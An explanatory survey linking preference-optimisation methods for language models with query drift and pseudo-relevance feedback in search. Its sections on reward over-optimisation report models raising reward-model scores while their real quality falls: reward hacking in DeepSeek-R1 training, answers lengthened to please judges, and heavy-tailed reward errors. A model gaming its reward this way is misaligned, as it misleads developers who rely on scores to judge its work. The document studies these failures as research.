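Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a lower temperature, the model chooses its most probable tokens more often, so its wrong solutions tend to be its most likely mistakes. Accuracy after training was higher with each harder kind of negative.

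The explanation from search only partly applies here. In DPO, the updates from easy negatives aren't tiny at first, but the model learns no arithmetic from them, and they can cause the squeezing effect.

Jin and colleagues also varied the temperature on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed model. Results improved as the temperature fell to about 1 for a Mistral model and 0.9 for a Gemma model. Below that, the sampled answers were so alike that the reward model could hardly separate good from bad, and results got worse. This is weaker evidence for hard negatives than the mathematics experiment, because the chosen answers came from the same samples and a lower temperature may have helped by improving those answers.

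### Learning from more than two answers

DPO compares two answers at a time, but search engines often learn from longer lists. If r(y) stands for β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the contrastive loss that Jin and colleagues borrowed from search is:

loss = −log( exp r(y_w) / ( exp r(y_w) + sum of exp r(y_l) over all rejected answers ) )

With one rejected answer, this is the DPO loss. ListMLE extends the idea to a full ranking by comparing the best answer with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on. The paper's version of LambdaRank, another search method, adds up the DPO loss for every pair in the ranking. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

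| Training | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| DPO | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| Contrastive | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| ListMLE | 49.8% | 38.0% |
| LambdaRank | 43.8% | 40.3% |

All three alternatives beat DPO, but they differed from it in more than the loss. The model wrote two answers per prompt for DPO and four for the others. The best of four answers is usually better than the best of two, so some of the gain probably came from better chosen answers.

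In a further experiment, the Gemma model wrote two new answers to each prompt in each of three rounds. Training on the best and worst answers from all rounds so far, instead of just the current one, raised the win rate from 66.6% to 72.5%. With the adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so most of the gain seems to reflect longer answers. Harder negatives are also a doubtful explanation, since the worst answer in the larger pool will often come from an earlier, weaker version of the model.

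### Better chosen answers

Pan and colleagues found that good chosen answers gave a large advantage. For each prompt, they used five answers that a reward model had scored as different in quality, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of these answers. Before training, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. The table shows the results for the larger of their two datasets.

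| Quality of the answer that varied | Rejected answer varied, chosen one always best | Chosen answer varied, rejected one always worst |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Varying the rejected answer changed the win rate by 3 points, and varying the chosen one changed it by 11. In another test, improving the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen answers raised it by only about 1 point.

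Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are an answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected answers, and ∝ means "proportional to". An answer that is never chosen gets a probability of 0 whether it makes up 20% or 40% of the rejected answers, so making bad answers worse changes little.

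Won and colleagues work in the other direction and derive which rejected answers would produce a given target model. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the ideal frequencies are:

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × ( π_ref(y) / π_target(y) )^β

Suppose the reference model gives polite and rude answers equally often, the target is 80% polite, and β is 1. Under the formula, 80% of the rejected answers would then be rude and 20% polite. So the best rejected answers are mostly the kind the model produces too often, not the worst imaginable. But a developer seldom knows the target probabilities in advance.

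Rejected answers may contribute almost nothing if they are unfiltered samples from the current model. As long as s is nearly the same for every pair, the pushes against these samples cancel out on average, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. The result is close to supervised training on the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues tested this and got win rates of 37.6% with such rejected answers and 35.8% with supervised training alone. The cancellation does not apply to the GSM8K experiment, because it used only wrong solutions as negatives.

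Rejected answers can matter more when the chosen ones contain nothing new. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) used a model's own summaries as both the chosen and the rejected examples. The chosen summary came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, and the rejected one from random sampling. Training on both raised GPT-J's score for faithfulness to the source from 89.2 to 91.6, compared with 89.9 after training on the chosen summaries alone. The rejected summaries were mostly less probable than the chosen ones, so they were not especially hard negatives. They may have helped because the aim was to keep the model closer to the text to which it already assigned the highest probability.

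### How far apart should a pair be?

A common way to make pairs is to sample several answers and take the best and worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this stops working as the number of samples grows. They sampled 200 answers per prompt and kept seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then tested the 21 possible pairs on four models.

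The best results generally came from pairing a chosen answer at or near the top with a rejected one two standard deviations below the mean. The next table shows a repeat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 answers per prompt, in which the chosen answer was always the best one.

| Reward of the rejected answer | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
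| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

Rejected answers with rewards anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean worked about equally well, so two below is not a precise optimum. In practice, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside this range.

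Training with the worst answers produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The worst of 400 answers is an outlier, so a model can learn to distinguish it from a good answer without learning much about how ordinary answers differ.

These results fit those of Pan and colleagues better than they first appear to. Both studies found that better chosen answers help. The "worst" answer in Pan's experiments was the worst of only five, so it was probably much less extreme than the worst of 400. When the chosen answer was the best one, the rejected answer closest to it gave the lowest win rate in both studies, though by a much smaller margin in Pan's.

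### Close in quality, probability or wording

A "hard" or "close" negative can mean three different things: a rejected answer with nearly the same reward as the chosen one, one that the model is likely to write, or one that resembles the chosen answer in wording or hidden vectors. Suppose a model often makes multiplication mistakes, and the chosen answer is "17 × 6 = 102".

| Rejected answer | Likely from this model? | Similar to the chosen answer? | Probable effect of training against it |
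|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 = 112" | Yes | Yes | Corrects a real mistake, with some risk of displacement |
| "60 + 48 makes 108" | Yes | Less so | Corrects a real mistake, with less risk |
| "The answer is 102" | Yes | Partly | Makes a correct answer less likely |
| "Whales are mammals" | No | No | Teaches no arithmetic |

The mathematics experiment by Jin and colleagues supports using mistakes that the model is likely to make as rejected examples. One baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) selects for this directly by sampling 16 answers to each factual question and using the most frequent wrong one as the rejected answer. The warning about displacement concerns the similarity between chosen and rejected answers, which the CHES score measures. A likely mistake can differ greatly from the chosen answer, so the two pieces of advice are compatible.

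Some pairs are similar by design. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), some rejected answers are fluent, follow the required format and name the right objects, but invent the objects' physical properties. A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by learning to prefer a particular style. For these pairs, adding a supervised term guards against displacement better than filtering does.

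Xiao and colleagues got poor results with pairs of high-reward answers, possibly for more than one reason. The training loss hardly fell, and they suggest that the model could not tell the answers apart. High-scoring answers from one model may also be worded similarly, which would add a risk of displacement. Some labels were probably wrong too, since judgements are unreliable when rewards are close. A wrongly rejected answer is much like a false negative in search.

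### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Close pairs are safer in mathematics than in creative writing, because a program can often check the labels. Even so, *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) avoids both the closest and the most distant pairs. It starts with about 600,000 mathematics solutions, discards those that are completely off track, and builds about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution is moderately wrong, for instance because it skips a step.

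Differences other than correctness can also be useful, however. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares two ways of pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Pairs that the model selected by acting as a judge kept improving its results for longer than random pairs did, although both kinds had the same correctness labels.

Open-ended writing has no such check. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that a reference answer is rarely the only best one, and uses a reward model to score several answers and form pairs. A narrow gap in those scores may reflect the reward model's errors or one person's taste, so a moderate gap is safer. For instructions with clear constraints, such as a length limit, people constructed and labeled the pairs by hand. The rejected answer in such a pair can break the constraint but be almost as good as the chosen one in every other respect.

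## Why does repeated feedback drift from the original aim?

Repeated feedback tends to drift when each round starts from the result of the last one, because errors build up and the original request loses influence. The usual defence is to return to the original query in every round or, in fine-tuning, to keep the same reference model. But this limits good changes as well as bad ones, so it works badly when the user's interest has changed.

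### Two meanings of drift

Query drift usually means that a modified query has moved off topic while the user still wants the same thing. Allan's *Incremental Relevance Feedback for Information Filtering* (1996) instead uses the phrase to mean a gradual change in what the user wants. The query should follow that change, whereas moving off topic is a failure.

A query can drift off topic even if every judgement is correct. Suppose someone interested in jaguars marks an article about their habitat as relevant, and half of the article is about logging. The system adds "timber" to the query along with "forest". The next results include more articles on logging, and one of them mentions jaguars, so the user marks it too and the system adds "sawmill". After a few rounds, the query is largely about forestry. *Revisiting Iterative Relevance Feedback for Document and Passage Retrieval* (Bi, Ai and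 Croft, 2019) gives the same explanation. Most documents cover several topics, and a system that learns from only one or two documents at a time can't determine which topic the user cared about.

### Following a change of interest

Allan studied filtering, in which a query may run for years against a stream of new documents and the judgements arrive a few at a time. The experiments used 50 TREC queries and about 8,500 judgements. Every update included the original query and added up to 100 new terms at a reduced weight.

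When the system forgot earlier judgements and learned only from the latest sixteenth, average precision was about 15% lower than with all of them. With smaller batches, the loss reached 40%. But the system could match full feedback by keeping statistics on only the 250 most important terms, without storing whole documents.

To simulate a change of interest, Allan paired queries that had some relevant documents in common. In one pair, the topic changed from fibre optics in actual use to the makers of fibre optics equipment. The system received judgements on the old topic, then on documents judged for both topics, then on the new topic. These judgements made the old query much better at finding documents on the new topic. It still did worse than a query that started from the new topic and received the same judgements, because every update added the old query back in. Adding it back mattered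 more when the change was abrupt, such as from Greenpeace's campaigns to corrupt officials.

Allan then shrank the stored statistics by 10% or 50% at each update so that old evidence faded. Both settings helped on the gradual changes. However, the judgements arrived in a fixed order, regardless of what the current query retrieved. An off-topic query therefore couldn't bring in more off-topic documents, as it could in the logging example, so the experiments don't show whether fading would make that problem worse.

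Iain Campbell and Keith van Rijsbergen made the age of a choice part of the definition of relevance. Campbell (2000), in *The Ostensive Model of Developing Information-Needs*, describes a need that changes as the searcher sees new material, and a system that infers the current need from the path the searcher has taken. A document's ostensive relevance is how strongly it indicates what the searcher wants now, so a recent choice counts for more than an old one.

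Ruthven, Lalmas and van Rijsbergen (2002), in *Ranking expansion terms using partial and ostensive evidence*, turn this into a formula by multiplying each relevant document by the number of the round in which the user marked it. A term's weight is its total divided by the highest total it could have had. In their example, two terms each occur in 7 of 21 relevant documents:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Weight |
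|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant documents | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | |
| Those with term t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 30/72 = 0.42 |
| Those with term s | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12/72 = 0.17 |

Term t gets more than twice the weight because its documents are mostly recent. Other systems discount old evidence faster. *An adaptive technique for content-based image retrieval* (Urban, Jose and van Rijsbergen, 2006) describes an image browser in which each chosen image has half the weight of the one chosen after it. After five choices, the latest image supplies 52% of the query and the first supplies 3%.

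People liked these systems, but there is little evidence that they retrieve more. The 18 design students who tested the image browser generally preferred it to a conventional search tool, but it also had a very different interface, which may explain the preference. In *An Ostensive Browsing and Searching on the Web*, Joho, Birbeck and Jose tested web search with 24 people and found that ostensive browsing did not make results easier to browse unless the system also suggested query terms. In one test by Ruthven and colleagues, six people rated the new method's terms as more useful than those of a standard formula, but found fewer relevant documents with them (9.6 per task, compared with 12.9).

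### Keeping the original query

The main defence against moving off topic is to build every new query from the original one. A standard way to do this is RM3, which represents both the query and the feedback as lists of word probabilities and mixes them:

new query = (1 − a) × original query + a × feedback words

Cummins (2016), in *Improved Query Topic Models via Pseudo-Relevant Pólya Document Models*, reports that this kind of mixing works reliably when a is about 0.5. The original query then makes up half of the new query, no matter how many rounds of feedback there are. If the system instead mixes the feedback with the previous query, the original query's share halves each round.

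| Round | Original's share, mixing with the last query | Original's share, mixing with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

After three rounds of mixing with the last query, the newest feedback has a share of 50%, the round before it 25%, and the first round 12.5%. The image browser deliberately uses the same halving. Mixing with the last query discounts the original request like any other old evidence, which is right if the user now wants something else and wrong if the feedback has drifted from what the user wants. The shares are the same in both cases, so a system can't use them to tell which has happened.

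The shares overstate the loss when feedback is good, since relevant documents often contain the words of the original query. The original query's share also falls more slowly under Rocchio's rule, because the rule adds feedback to the old query without shrinking it. If β is 0.75, there is no negative feedback, and the vectors are similar in size with no words in common, the original query's share after three rounds is 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.75), or about 31%.

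### Experiments on repeated rounds

Bi and colleagues tried building each query from the previous query and the latest judgements. The queries drifted severely, and the method did much worse than returning to the original query. But the better version also kept all the earlier judgements, and Allan's results show that losing those is harmful in itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the original query.

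The main experiments kept the original query and the full set of judgements, and varied the number of rounds. A simulated user judged ten results in total, either all at once or over two, five or ten rounds. The table shows MAP for two of the four methods tested.

| Collection and method | No feedback | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, RM3 | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.324 |
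| News articles, Rocchio | 0.255 | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| Web pages, RM3 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.343 | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| Web pages, Rocchio | 0.295 | 0.316 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| Short passages, RM3 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Short passages, Rocchio | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.139 |

More rounds of feedback clearly helped only with passages, which averaged 45 words and usually stayed on one topic. On web pages, which averaged 893 words and were much more mixed, RM3 got slightly worse as the rounds increased, even though the scoring favoured more rounds. Results kept the rank at which the user first saw them, so with one round the first ten all came from the unimproved query, while with ten rounds the system could improve every result after the first.

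Anchoring to the original query therefore limits drift but doesn't prevent it. *LoL* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, from a single round of pseudo-relevance feedback on MS MARCO. RM3 raised the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 1,000 results from 85.7% to 86.9%, but the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top, fell from 0.187 to 0.167.

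Their own defence was regularisation, which adds a penalty to a training objective to discourage unwanted solutions. They trained a neural network to rewrite a query from its top results, and made it do so twice for each query, with different numbers of documents. The penalty was:

max( 0, loss with more documents − loss with fewer documents )

The penalty is 0 unless the extra documents made the query worse, so the network learns to ignore misleading material. With five feedback documents, mean reciprocal rank was 0.3514 with the penalty and 0.3485 without it, compared with 0.3301 for the original query. Most of the gain therefore came from the rest of the training. Regularisation doesn't always help. Cummins notes that an earlier regularised feedback model did worse than the simpler one it was meant to improve.

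### When the reference model moves

In iterative alignment, the newest model writes the answers in each round. The developer must separately decide whether to use it as the reference model too, which determines how far the model can drift.

The effect is easy to calculate if the reward r stays fixed and every round reaches the best solution of the penalised objective. Call the strength of the penalty b and the original model π_0. As in the derivation of DPO, one round gives:

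π_1(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / b )

If π_1 becomes the next reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again:

π_2(y | x) ∝ π_1(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / b ) ∝ π_0(y | x) × exp( 2 r(x, y) / b )

After T rounds the factor is exp( T r(x, y) / b ), the same as for a single round with a penalty of b / T. Five rounds at b = 0.1 therefore end at the same model as one round at b = 0.02. If the reference instead stays at π_0, every round has the same best solution, and extra rounds can only bring the model closer to it.

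Suppose a model pads 1% of its answers with useless detail, and the reward model mistakenly scores padded answers 0.3 higher than other answers. If b is 0.1, each reset multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e³, or about 20.

| Round | Padded answers, reference reset | Padded answers, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |
| 5 | >99.9% | 17% |

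A penalty that looks strict in each round can thus allow almost any change over several.

After T rounds, the model's log-probability is log π_0 + T r / b plus a constant. This is closer to repeated Rocchio than to repeated RM3, because the original model's term keeps its weight of 1 while the feedback term grows. If developers train a new reward model each round, the sum of all the rewards used replaces T r. Errors that differ between reward models partly cancel out in that sum, but an error they share, such as scoring longer responses too highly, grows with each round.

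A compromise is to move the reference only halfway, by averaging the log-probabilities of the original and the newest model. Then, up to a constant:

log π_T = log π_0 + ( r_T + r_(T−1) / 2 + r_(T−2) / 4 + … ) / b

The original keeps its full weight, while older rewards fade as in the ostensive model. With a fixed reward, the total never exceeds 2r / b, so five or fifty rounds at b = 0.1 would drift no further from the original than one round at b = 0.05.

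Real training seldom reaches the best solution, so each round usually moves the model less than these formulas predict. With DPO, a reset also returns the factor s to 0.5 for every pair, so old pairs still in the data are weighted as heavily as they were at the start.

### Which methods reset it?

Published methods differ in whether they reset the reference model each round. Wei Xiong and colleagues' iterative method from 2024 keeps the original reference throughout. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues (2024), replaces it with the previous round's model. It raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6% in four rounds, with gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The program that checked the final answers made few mistakes, so the resets had little error to amplify.

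Long reinforcement learning runs also vary in how they handle the reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero, its 2025 reasoning model. *ProRL* (Nvidia, 2025) also resets the reference from time to time, because otherwise the penalty for moving away from it comes to dominate the loss and training stalls. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

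All of these methods improved benchmark scores, but that doesn't show what the resets contributed. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by comparing DPO with a version that updates the reference during training. The second version did better, even when the model had moved far from its starting point. Distance from the original model is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the signal driving the movement is wrong.

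Developers also discount old data. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training and trained mainly on the newest comparisons. The reason differs from Campbell's. People's preferences may not have changed, but the old comparisons concern answers that the current model no longer writes. Reusing answers from earlier rounds, as Jin and colleagues did, is closer to Allan's stored judgements.

### Reward over-optimisation

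Reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, can still occur with a fixed reference. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

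The true score rose at first and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the curve had a simple form:

gain in true score = d × ( u − v × d )

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and u and v are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = u / (2v) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

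The divergence penalty only made the model stop sooner, much as ending training early would. It did not improve the true score at any given distance.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with DPO and related methods got worse as they moved away from the reference model, often before finishing one pass through the training data.

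Developers have since learned to manage over-optimisation, but they have not eliminated it. In the final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, its developers used the general preference reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the preference reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contest problems fell. Rewards that a program can check leave less room for error but still leave some, as in the 2026 example of the reward hacks in Google's small Gemini training run.

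### Longer and more similar answers

Longer answers are the most visible symptom of drift. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model over several rounds, and its average answer more than doubled in length between the first round and the third. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but the benchmark's judge tends to score long answers higher, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from length.

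The loss itself can also lengthen answers. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each token in a long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so wrong answers grow longer. A better reward model would not have fixed this, but removing the division made answers shorter without making the model less accurate.

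Under the formula for repeated rounds, diversity falls even when the reward is nearly perfect. Suppose two answers are equally good and start out equally likely, but the reward model scores one of them 0.05 higher. With b at 0.1, the higher-scoring answer has 62% of their combined probability after one round and 92% after five rounds with resets.

Ting Wu, Xuefeng Li and Pengfei Liu observed something similar in *Progress or Regress?* (2024). Over repeated rounds of training on its own solutions, a model became more accurate on a single attempt, but its solutions became less varied and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A benchmark that allows one attempt would have shown only the improvement.

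Researchers disagree about whether this narrowing is unavoidable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models solved more problems when each had many. In contrast, *ProRL* reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that the base model never solved in any number of attempts. That model was trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with specific measures to keep its answers varied. The two results are compatible if narrowing is the default and enough effort can prevent it.

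### What an anchor cannot do

An anchor preserves the faults of the starting point as well as its strengths. If someone types "jaguar" and wants the animal, RM3 with equal mixing keeps at least half of the expanded query's weight on a word that also matches cars. Feedback then has to correct for a badly chosen query again in every round.

A reference model has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose it gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. With b at 0.1, the good answer needs a reward lead of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, to become as likely as the bad one. If the good answer starts at one in a million and the bad one has nearly all the rest, the lead has to be about 1.4. An answer that starts at 0 stays there. The penalty in effect counts the model's habits as evidence of which answers are good, which is a mistake for any habit that fine-tuning was meant to correct.

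The penalty also measures how much the probabilities have changed, not how much harm the change does. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined an extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger overestimates become less likely only slowly, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference and becoming no more useful. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors. Where these errors exist, keeping the model closer to the reference would not help, and the reward itself would need correcting.

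## What happens when a system labels its own examples?

A system that treats its own best results as correct usually does better on average but worse on a minority of cases, often those where its initial results were poor. Search researchers found this with pseudo-relevance feedback, and language models that train on their own judgements show a similar pattern. Random labelling mistakes mostly slow learning, but mistakes that many labels share teach the system something false, and it can't detect them by checking its own judgements.

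### Feedback without a user

The relevance weights of Robertson and Sparck Jones depend on knowing which documents are relevant. In *Using Probabilistic Models of Document Retrieval Without Relevance Information* (1979), Bruce Croft and David Harper proposed a way to search before anyone had judged a document. For the first search, they assumed that every query term was equally likely to occur in a relevant document, so a term's weight depended mainly on its rarity. The system then treated the top results as relevant, recalculated the weights from them and searched again.

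Later systems also took new words from the top results. At TREC in 1994, Chris Buckley and colleagues at Cornell added 300 to 530 terms to each query. The terms came from documents known to be relevant in some experiments and from unjudged top results in others. Retrieval improved by 7% to 25%.

The method works because the top results are much richer in relevant documents than the rest of the collection. If 8 of the top 10 are relevant, only 20% of the labels are wrong, and the words that the eight share outweigh the stray words in the other two. But 80% of the labels are wrong when someone searches for "jaguar", wants the animal, and gets eight car reviews in the top ten. The system may then add "engine" and "dealer" to the query, which helps people looking for the car but not this person.

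A poor first search therefore gives poor labels, which make the second search worse. In 2004, Giambattista Amati, Claudio Carpineto and Giovanni Romano described it as well known that query expansion raises MAP over a whole set of queries but hurts the queries with the worst results. The failed queries that Wang and colleagues studied are an extreme case. Nearly every label was wrong, and ordinary feedback lowered MAP.

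Even a helpful expansion contains many useless terms. In 2008, Guihong Cao and colleagues tested expansion terms one at a time by adding each to the query and measuring the change in average precision. Fewer than 18% of the terms helped, roughly a quarter to a third hurt, depending on the collection, and the rest made little difference.

### Filtering the top results

In *Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (1998), Mandar Mitra, Amit Singhal and Chris Buckley tried to improve the labels. A document can match a short query well by covering one of the query's ideas thoroughly and ignoring the others. For the query "jaguar rainforest tree", an article on rainforest trees may rank highly without mentioning jaguars. Mitra and colleagues therefore reranked the top results of the first search and took their feedback documents from the top of the new ranking.

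In their first version, a person had to write a Boolean filter for each query, listing the ideas that a relevant document should mention and the alternative words for each idea. Some filters also required the words to occur close together. Marti Hearst had proposed similar filters for improving short queries.

The automatic version used word statistics to judge whether two query terms express the same idea. It lists the query terms that a document contains from the rarest, t₁, to the most common, and computes:

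score = idf(t₁) + sum over the other terms tᵢ of idf(tᵢ) × min( 1 − P(tᵢ | tⱼ) )

Inverse document frequency (idf) is a weight that is higher for rarer terms. P(tᵢ | tⱼ) is the share of retrieved documents containing tⱼ that also contain tᵢ, and the minimum runs over all terms tⱼ earlier in the list. A term that usually accompanies a rarer one adds little to the score.

Suppose "rainforest" has an idf of 4, and "jaguar" and "tree" each have an idf of 3. Of the retrieved documents that contain "rainforest", 90% also contain "tree" and 10% contain "jaguar". If we add the weights, an article with "rainforest" and "tree" scores 7, and so does an article with "rainforest" and "jaguar". Under the new formula, the "tree" article scores 4 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.3 and the "jaguar" article scores 4 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.7, so the "jaguar" article is more likely to supply feedback.

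Reranking substantially improved average precision and precision in the top 20 results compared with unfiltered expansion. The automatic version needed little extra computation and performed about as well as the best manual one, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a person's knowledge of the topic.

But roughly 25% of the queries still drifted. Reranking can't help if the first search found no relevant documents, because it only reorders what the system already has. The filter also uses only the query's words, so it may not distinguish between two articles that both mention jaguars and rainforests when only one answers the user's question.

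### Predicting, combining and limiting

Another defence is to expand a query only when expansion is likely to help. Steve Cronen-Townsend, Yun Zhou and Bruce Croft proposed in 2004 to run the search with and without expansion and compare the word probabilities in the results. If the two differed too much, the system returned the original results. Amati and colleagues instead computed a score for each query that correlated with the gain from expansion, and expanded only the queries whose score suggested a benefit. This did about as well as no expansion on the worst queries, and better than expanding every query overall.

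Even an imperfect predictor of harmful expansions can greatly reduce the number of harmed queries, although the average may hardly change. Suppose expansion raises average precision by 0.06 on 70 queries and lowers it by 0.05 on the other 30. Expanding all 100 raises MAP by 0.027. If a predictor blocks 18 of the 30 harmful expansions and 14 of the 70 useful ones, MAP rises by 0.028 instead, and the number of harmed queries falls from 30 to 12.

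In 2007, Kevyn Collins-Thompson and Jamie Callan combined several feedback models, each built from a random sample of the top documents. They also varied the query. A word from one odd document appears in few of the samples, so combining the models removes much of the noise. Sampling documents made the feedback more precise, and varying the query improved the worst cases.

Two years later, Collins-Thompson treated query expansion like an investment, with an expected gain and a risk. The method chose terms under several constraints at once, such as covering every part of the query, and added few or none when the evidence was weak. It significantly reduced the number and size of failures without lowering the average gain.

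### Neural search and generated text

Pseudo-relevance feedback still helps neural search engines, though modestly. *Simple Yet Effective Pseudo Relevance Feedback with Rocchio’s Technique and Text Classification* (Liu, 2022) tested Rocchio's rule on MS MARCO with both word-count vectors and learned ones. The rule raised average precision by about 0.03 to 0.04 and matched or beat RM3 in most tests.

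Liu also trained classifiers that treated the top results as relevant and the bottom results as non-relevant. The classifiers improved on the first search too, especially with learned vectors, but Rocchio's rule always did better, and adding a classifier to it made little difference. Negative examples from the bottom of the ranking barely improved Rocchio's rule either. They are probably labelled correctly, but a system learns little from such easy negatives.

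Human judgements raised one team's average precision from 0.321 to 0.392 in the final round of TREC-COVID, a search evaluation on pandemic research that Liu describes. This gain of 0.07 is about twice what pseudo-feedback added on MS MARCO, but the collections differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the value of human judgement.

A neural network can also learn how to use unreliable feedback. ANCE-PRF, which HongChien Yu, Chenyan Xiong and Jamie Callan introduced in 2021, trains a query encoder to encode the query together with its top results. It raised ANCE's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO from 0.330 to 0.344. The network receives no relevance labels for a new query. But it trained on human relevance labels, so it could learn which parts of the top results tend to mislead.

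More recent systems use a language model to write the feedback document. In HyDE, a 2022 method by Luyu Gao and colleagues, the model writes a passage that might answer the query, and the search engine looks for real passages with similar vectors. The generated passage may contain false claims, but it often uses the vocabulary of a good answer. HyDE raised the MAP of an untuned neural retriever from 0.240 to 0.418 on one set of TREC queries. Query2doc, from 2023, adds a generated passage to the query itself, which improved keyword search by 3% to 15%.

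These gains shrink or reverse when the search engine is already good. Orion Weller and colleagues tested 11 expansion methods with 24 retrieval models on 12 datasets in 2023, and found that expansion usually helped weak retrievers and harmed strong ones. Expansion adds both missing vocabulary and noise, and a strong retriever has less need for the vocabulary. Kenya Abe and colleagues reported in 2025 that generated expansions also fail when the language model lacks knowledge of the subject or the query is ambiguous. When the query is ambiguous, the model picks one meaning and narrows the search to it, as a page of car reviews would narrow a search for "jaguar" to cars.

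### A model as the judge

In alignment, the label usually comes from a model that compares two answers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic popularised this approach with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model chose the less harmful answer according to written principles. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels. On summarisation, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised model it started from 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%.

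AI labels can therefore be nearly as useful as human ones, at least for summaries. This is better than pseudo-relevance feedback would suggest, probably because judging an answer is a separate task from writing it. A language model that rereads its answer may detect a mistake it made while writing, whereas a search engine gains no new information by assuming its top result is relevant.

Self-rewarding training uses one model both to write responses and to judge them. In the Llama 2 experiment by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, the model improved at both tasks. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs first rose from 65.1% to 78.7% through training on an initial set of judgements that the researchers had checked against human rankings. Two rounds of self-rewarding training then raised it only to 81.7%.

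*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Tianhao Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a third task, in which the model compares its own judgements and trains on the results. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Another AI model judged the benchmark responses, so responses that more closely fit a bias shared by the two models would count as improvements.

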